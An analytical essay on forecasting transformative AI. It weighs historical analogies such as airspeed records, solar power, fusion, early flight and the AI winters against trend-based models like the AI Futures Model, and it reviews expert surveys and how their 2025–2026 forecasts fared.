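To use a past technology as evidence about AI, a forecaster has to say what the two have in common that would make them develop alike. They also have to choose the reference class before knowing how its members turned out. *Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?*, an opinion piece on a Springer Nature site, ignores the second requirement. It argues that rethinking basic concepts often precedes scientific revolutions, citing the wave theory of light, Planck's quanta and non-Euclidean geometry.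 All three succeeded, so they can't show how often such rethinking fails or how long it usually takes.

### Airspeed, solar power and fusion

Airspeed records rose as jets replaced propellers and better jets replaced the first ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that they rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. The British government had ordered this research aircraft because Britain was far behind in supersonic design, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. From 1956 to 1965, the records rose by 129 mph a year.

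Then progress stopped. The SR-71, an American spy plane, reached about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph) in 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still gives it as the fastest crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year, it would now be about 8,600 mph.

As early as 1957, intercontinental missiles flew five times as fast as the SR-71 later would, so physics did not require aircraft speeds to stop rising. Astral Codex Ten attributes the halt to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next type of engine. Airlines had little use for such an engine. They retired Concorde, which was much slower than the SR-71, in 2003 and have not replaced it.

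If AI progress is like progress in airspeed, it will continue through a succession of techniques until nobody wants to pay for the next one. Demand could fall early if AI costs more to run than it earns. But if customers lose interest because AI does most of their work well enough, transformative AI will already have arrived. A sceptic who uses this analogy therefore has to expect demand to fall while AI is still far from being able to do most of that work.

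Solar power is the usual counterexample. Alexander reproduces a chart of successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly expected new installations to level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The agency does, though, present its main scenarios as the results of governments' stated policies, not as predictions. The analogy to AI is plausible because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, which attracts more buyers, and better AI models similarly bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

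Alexander chose solar power for a "hall of fame" of forecasts that wrongly predicted a plateau, alongside UN birth-rate projections and the sigmoid fitted to METR's data. Because he picked these cases for being wrong, they show that forecasters can announce a plateau much too early, but not how often they do. Forecasters who assume an S-curve can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who thought SWE-bench Verified scores were on the steep part of the curve and would reach around 90% by the end of 2025, but they reached only 80.9%.

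Fusion shows how a technology can pass a milestone and still be far from useful. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California hit a target with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and got 3.15 megajoules out. It was the first time a laboratory fusion experiment had released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the output was about 1% of the electricity used. A power plant would also have to repeat the process many times a minute, cheaply, for years.

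The gap between the two measures resembles the one between AI's scores on tidy tests and its performance in messy jobs. But a fusion reactor that returns half the electricity it uses has no customers, so the work depends on governments and patient investors, whereas an AI system that can do half of a job may already be worth paying for. Fusion therefore shows how milestones can overstate progress, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a technology improves when people buy unfinished versions of it.

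### Flight and the nuclear chain reaction

On 9 October 1903, a New York Times editorial mocked a failed attempt at flight by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. IFLScience's *The New York Times said machines wouldn't fly for a million years* quotes the editorial, which supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, or ten thousand if it started with none. On that basis, the editorial estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years to build a flying machine, but the Wright brothers flew 69 days after it was published.

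This forecast was an analogy that failed the first requirement. Evolution works by inheritance over many generations, while an engineer can change a wing in an afternoon. But the newspaper was right about Langley's machine. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the machine barely flew even after another engineer redesigned it years later. The newspaper's mistake was to judge the whole field by one failure, as people did after GPT-5.

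The astronomer Simon Newcomb published his own doubts on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers' flight, as *They Wouldn't Believe* notes. People usually quote him as saying that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical machine for flying long distances. Today in Science History attributes that sentence to a later book and quotes a more hopeful one from the October article, in which Newcomb thought people in the twentieth century would quite likely discover natural forces that would let them fly between continents faster than a bird.

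Newcomb thought flight needed a missing discovery, which is essentially premise A1. He also had a physical argument, which a newspaper summarised in *The Prospects for Flying*. If an inventor enlarges a flying machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore has to support twice as much weight on each square metre of wing.

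The geometry is correct, but it limits only one way of building aircraft. Lift grows with the square of speed, so flying 41% faster makes up for the extra weight, and designers could also use lighter engines and materials. In 1919 two British airmen flew across the Atlantic without any newly discovered force. Direct evidence would have served Newcomb better than either argument. The day before his article appeared, the Wrights were making glides of up to 70 seconds in North Carolina.

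The nuclear chain reaction required a discovery. In September 1933, according to The Times, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a British scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was referring to the method then in use, firing protons at atoms, and he was right that it would never be a practical source of power. Leo Szilard later recalled that the newspaper report got him thinking, and that he soon had the idea of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

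In 1933, the key discovery behind nuclear power was still missing and nobody could predict when it would come, but a sceptic who concluded that nuclear power was far off would have been wrong. Once physicists had made the discovery, development took only a few years, largely because the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the Manhattan Project. An equally good idea without such funding might have taken decades.

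Neither case shows that expert dismissal signals imminent success. Experts also dismissed perpetual-motion machines, but because they were right, people rarely retell those stories. To learn from expert dismissals in general, we would need a list that included the correct ones.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts tried to use a collection of cases, rather than single anecdotes, to learn how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its own trend. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It then found historical data for 38 trends, such as building heights and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

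AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years:

jump = progress since the last record ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. The size of the jump depends on what shape researchers assume the earlier trend had. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fitted the earlier data better.

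*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 cases in which progress jumped at least ten years ahead of trend, and in 39 of them the jump was at least a hundred years. Many of the 88 occurred in such patchy data that they might not mean much. Only 14 of the 39 larger jumps were clear departures from an established trend. Ten events produced those 14, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, intercontinental missiles and nuclear weapons. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

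About a third of the trends in AI Impacts (2019) contained at least one large, clear jump. This is far too high as a base rate for technology in general, because the team was looking for jumps. AI Impacts says its cases are probably heavily skewed towards them and treats its frequencies as rough upper limits.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It counts 12 of them (24%) as having seen a big jump, and guesses that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. AI Impacts' own figure is four times as high. The list is a better reference class, but the judgments are rougher because they came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles.

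By either count, most cases had no large, clear jump, though Grace found such jumps more common than she had expected. This doesn't show that transformative AI is far off, because a field can change direction without such a jump. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data. The Wrights' first flight isn't among the ten events either. AI Impacts treats measures that start from zero separately, and at 30 mph the first aeroplane was no faster than the ocean liners of a few years later. Aircraft then improved steadily for 16 years until one could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, and the speed record for the crossing jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

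Fast progress also makes a jump harder to achieve by this measure. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a jump of ten years would require 30 extra doublings, or a billionfold increase. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a work-year in 28 months without counting as a jump. A trillion-dollar AI project would count as only a small jump in spending, because it would cost about 25 times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, which is a little over two years of growth at Anthropic's current rate.

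How the pace changed matters more for forecasting. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, after the first high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, the faster trend that follows a new paradigm in AI may matter more than the initial jump, and extending the old trend would underestimate progress.

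### Early optimism and the AI winters

AI's own history seems to be the closest analogy. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by about 1978. Both were wrong, and sceptics often conclude that today's forecasts should be dismissed too.

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the early forecasts were less extreme than people commonly claim. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied ever saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected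 adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. By 2022, the first two groups, more than half the sample, had been proved wrong.

The first "AI winter", a period of lower funding and expectations, began around 1973, when the American and British governments cut their support. Historians disagree about how severe it was, and one counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. By 1986 one such system was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988 before it slumped again.

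Muehlhauser thinks the second boom was about useful products, with little expectation of human-level AI, so its collapse is poor evidence about AGI forecasts. It is better evidence about investment, since the expert systems industry collapsed even though it had paying customers and its products produced measurable savings. A similar slump today would slow the growth of compute, and several of the short-timeline forecasts depend on that growth.

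The failed forecasts of the 1960s show that researchers' enthusiasm is a bad guide. If researchers are equally enthusiastic whether AI is near or far, their enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to expect AI sooner or later. Experts also sometimes underestimate progress. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

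Forecasts based on measured trends differ from Simon's and Good's because someone can check the trend each year. Simon and Good had no series of results comparable to METR's. But trend-based forecasts have failed too. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extended trends in computing power until computers matched the brain. Computers did keep improving, but the forecasts also relied on the weaker assumption that human-level AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough.

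Modern forecasts rely on the same weak inference. METR's data can support a prediction that models will soon complete month-long software tasks, but not the further claim that such models will transform the economy. Many early AI researchers similarly believed that a program that played chess brilliantly would have captured the core of human intelligence, but chess programs eventually beat every human player without being able to do anything else. Today's models do well in many fields, which makes the mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

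The sceptics of the time did better when they said what was missing. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, which he thought might be very difficult to invent. Groups of its components would work together, and no single part would have an easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network, and deep learning made such networks dominant about fifty years later. Shannon's suggestion is the best historical support for Argument A, because AI did need a different approach and that approach took decades to succeed.

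### What each case predicts

The table gives the prediction for AI if the likeness holds.

| Case | Deciding feature | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Demand | Progress continues through new techniques, then stops when nobody will pay for the next one |
| Solar power | Demand and investment, which reinforce each other | Growth outlasts repeated forecasts of a plateau |
| Fusion | Investment and difficult engineering | Systems pass famous milestones decades before they are economically important |
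| Powered flight | A supposed physical limit that applied to one design | Better versions of known methods succeed despite arguments that they can't |
| Chain reaction | A missing idea, then huge investment | Nobody can date the breakthrough, but development afterwards takes only a few years |
| AI in the 1960s | A missing idea | Optimism fails, and the right approach takes decades |
| Expert systems | Demand and investment | Useful products don't prevent a slump |

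These cases are famous for their outcomes, so counting how many rows favour each side would be pointless. They are more useful for working out what a forecaster has to believe. None of the technologies stopped at a physical limit. Limits on energy and chips could make AI the first to do so, but they constrain how fast compute can grow, and better algorithms can partly make up for that.

Demand and investment currently support the solar analogy, since AI companies' revenue and spending are both growing several-fold a year. These are also the features that can change fastest, as the expert-systems companies discovered. A forecaster can check them each quarter and revise the forecast if they weaken.

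Nobody can monitor a missing idea in the same way. The chain reaction came nine years after Rutherford's dismissal, and deep learning came about fifty years after Shannon's suggestion, so the wait can be short or long. AI research now has far more people and computing power than it had in 1961, which makes another fifty-year wait less likely. A sceptic who relies on the 1960s should still name the missing ability, as Shannon did. The most plausible candidate today is learning that changes the model itself, and evidence about that ability should count for more than any of these analogies.

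## How current forecasts combine the evidence

Forecasters of advanced AI have to weigh measured trends against the chance that an important idea is still missing. Some build an explicit model, which lets readers see where a missing idea would change the predicted date. Others run panels and surveys, which collect predicted dates from many people whose reasons may have little in common.

### Inside the AI Futures model

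AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed example of a trend-based forecast. Its builders include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model has three stages:

- Stage 1 ends with an *Automated Coder*, which can replace an AI company's entire programming staff.
- Stage 2 ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which also matches the best human researchers' "taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The company no longer needs human researchers.
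- Stage 3 covers what follows, including *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The first stage extends METR's time-horizon trend. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, and the model estimates when AI will reach it. The trend can slow if compute and staff grow more slowly, or speed up as AI helps with research. Even without these effects, each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the last, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

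The next table shows how much the required horizon matters, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (the 10% is invented).

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.4 | mid-2029 | early 2028 | autumn 2027 |
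| One work-year | 9.0 | mid-2031 | spring 2029 | spring 2028 |
| Three work-years | 10.6 | mid-2032 | autumn 2029 | summer 2028 |
| 100 work-years | 15.6 | spring 2035 | mid-2031 | late 2028 |

At a steady seven months per doubling, requiring a horizon of 100 work-years instead of one work-month delays the forecast date by six years. In the last column, it delays the date by only 15 months, because the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029 whatever level the forecaster requires. Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be necessary. When he replaced his accelerating trend with an exponential one and kept his other inputs, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

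The later stages rest on less evidence. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". In its median case, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

Forecasters could account for a possible need for new methods in three ways. They could change the slope of the trend, and Kokotajlo wondered whether to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm would change it. They could also change the time horizon required. If programmers need an ability that language models can't acquire, such as learning on the job for months, then no horizon on METR's tasks would be long enough. Or they could adjust the model's answer afterwards. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown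 flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data, and left a 10% chance of a wait beyond 2085.

Kokotajlo thinks continual learning and learning from little data are the most plausible limits of today's methods, but he doubts that AI needs either one before it can automate AI research. Companies could pool the experience of all their deployed agents, give models huge file stores and update their parameters regularly. He expects the new paradigms to follow soon after AI research speeds up, whereas in Argument A the new paradigm has to come first. We can't tell from the model which order is right, because extending the trend to an Automated Coder already assumes that current methods get that far.

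### The updates of 2026

The December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*. Most of that shift came from better modelling, such as allowing for ideas getting harder to find, rather than from new evidence.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimates of the trend's doubling time because new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

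*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a second way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. It estimates the current *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The date would be autumn 2027 if the current uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and spring 2030 if it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure.

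A third method, based on revenue, gave a similar date, and AI Futures Project found the agreement somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later.

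The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecasts on the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

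To update the model, the group kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result deserves caution, because an observation that a model considered very unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, and a rival model would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. Their confidence should fall to

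0.9 × 0.04/(0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 55%.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have changed them months earlier.

### Dates without a mechanism

AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers in September 2026, but they had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Their pooled answer gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance of the automation of every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading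 companies, which now publish less at those venues.

A pooled date can hide disagreement about whether AI needs a new paradigm. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the participants for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability after 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Suppose one respondent gives a 90% chance by 2035 because current methods are enough, and another gives 10% because AI needs a new paradigm. The average is 50% by 2035, which neither respondent believes.

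*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that has the advantage of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as the public. Some of its questions are easy to misread. A correction to *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, concerns a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. This was the share of panellists that the experts predicted would say the scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure that progress would be slower could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

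For Metaculus, a public forecasting site, AI Futures Project cites a figure that combines its forecasts with those of the prediction market Manifold.

| Forecast | Target | Made in | 50% date | Assumption about new paradigms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | AI gets there without one |
| Lifland, in AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2030 | The same, with extra time for unknown problems |
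| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | The recent acceleration continues without one |
| Metaculus and Manifold, in AI Futures Project | AGI, definition not given | cited December 2025 | 2030 | None stated |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 | None stated |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | December 2024 | 2098 | None stated |
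| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2026 | After 2039 (25% by 2039, if it arrives this century) | None stated |

None of these targets is transformative AI, and the earliest dates are for systems that only have to do AI research. A panel avoids the risk that one flawed model determines the answer. But if a new result shows that language models can learn on the job, a reader can't tell how far to move a panel's date, because nobody knows how many of its members assumed that language models can't.

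### Combining the views

A reader can make the disagreement about paradigms explicit. Let p be the chance that current methods are enough, *a* the chance of transformative AI within 15 years if they are, and *b* the chance if they aren't. Then

total chance = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With p at 50%, *a* at 70% and *b* at 30%, the total is 35% + 15% = 50%. The next table changes one input at a time by 20 percentage points.

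| Input changed | Total if 20 points lower | Total if 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| p, current methods are enough | 42% | 58% |
| *a*, arrival if they are | 40% | 60% |
| *b*, arrival if they aren't | 40% | 60% |

Whether AI needs a new paradigm, the question people argue about most, has the smallest effect here because a change in p is multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b*, which is only 0.4. If a new paradigm would arrive so quickly that *a* and *b* were equal, p would have no effect.

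How much *a* and *b* matter depends on p. Someone who shares Marcus's 2022 view that AI almost certainly needs a shift might set p at 10%. The total is then 34%, and 27 of those points come from *b*. Raising *b* by 20 points adds 18 points to the total, while raising *a* by 20 adds only 2. To get the total below 10% with *a* still at 70%, they would have to lower *b* to about 3%. Someone can therefore be confident that language models are a dead end and still not have enough reason to confidently forecast a long wait.

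If AGI and transformative AI arrive together, the earlier waiting-time estimates can be used to set *b*. Under Lindy's law, there is a 47% chance that one more shift as large as the transformer, followed by seven years of development, will be complete within 15 years. If AI needs three such shifts, the chance is 10%. With the original *p* and *a*, these values of *b* give totals of 59% and 40%. The value of *a* is equally disputable. A forecaster as cautious as Erdil about how long revenue can keep growing might set *a* at 40%, which lowers the original total to 35%.

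Over shorter periods, *p* matters much more. For a three-year forecast, suppose *a* is 30% and *b* is 2%, because a new paradigm would hardly have time to mature. Raising *p* from 30% to 70% then roughly doubles the total, from 10% to 22%.

An October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews asked about p more directly than the AAAI survey did. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Counting half of the "might be" group as thinking current methods were enough would make p about 33% and the total 43%. This is a rough way to choose p, since the share of a small sample that believes something is not the probability that it is true.

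In the same survey, 66% of researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have given one of those answers while also saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which suggests that they don't equate needing a breakthrough with a long wait.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that can do every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

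*AI 2027* is easier to check because it describes the intervening years in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace and 27 months at 90%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later, so events can run behind the scenario without their medians being wrong.

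The overall grade mixes different measures. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's uplift to research was at only 17% of the predicted level. At 17% of the pace, the two-year event would take almost twelve years. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This had been the measure on which the scenario looked worst, and the estimate changed largely because someone had finally studied it from inside a company.

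The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also forecast too little progress.

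| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
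| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd says his own early forecasts were often halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. If other forecasters did the same, the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons are closer to one mistake about the pace of progress than to three independent mistakes.

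AI Impacts' respondents made a more surprising error in forecasting when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median date was about 2054, but OpenAI claimed a solution of Navier–Stokes in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. The 2054 date was also twelve years later than the survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task. The questions were worded differently and AI Impacts pooled the answers differently, but it is hard to see how both dates could fit one coherent picture of AI progress.

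### From benchmarks to transformative AI

Forecasters who were too low on benchmarks are not necessarily too late on transformative AI. In Todd's comparison, forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but the last row shows they were about right that its effect on GDP and employment would still be small. Anyone who had predicted economic effects from benchmark scores alone could have done worse, even with perfect foresight about the scores. The effects may lag behind the scores, or the scores may have less to do with them than people assumed. A year or two of data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

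Accurate benchmark predictions wouldn't validate a long-range forecast. The AI Digest's survey found that people who expected human-level machines early and those who expected them late predicted the next year's results about equally well. Short-range skill may not carry over to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions (what would follow if something else happened), they did significantly worse. Forecasts of transformative AI depend on a chain of such conditions, and nobody has a record of successful predictions on that question.

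A forecast could also predict METR's chart perfectly and still be wrong by years about when AI can do a programmer's job, because AI's time horizon varies widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A 16-hour horizon on METR's chart would then correspond to about 320 hours on the first kind of work and five to eight hours on the second. At four months per doubling, that gap equals almost two years of progress.
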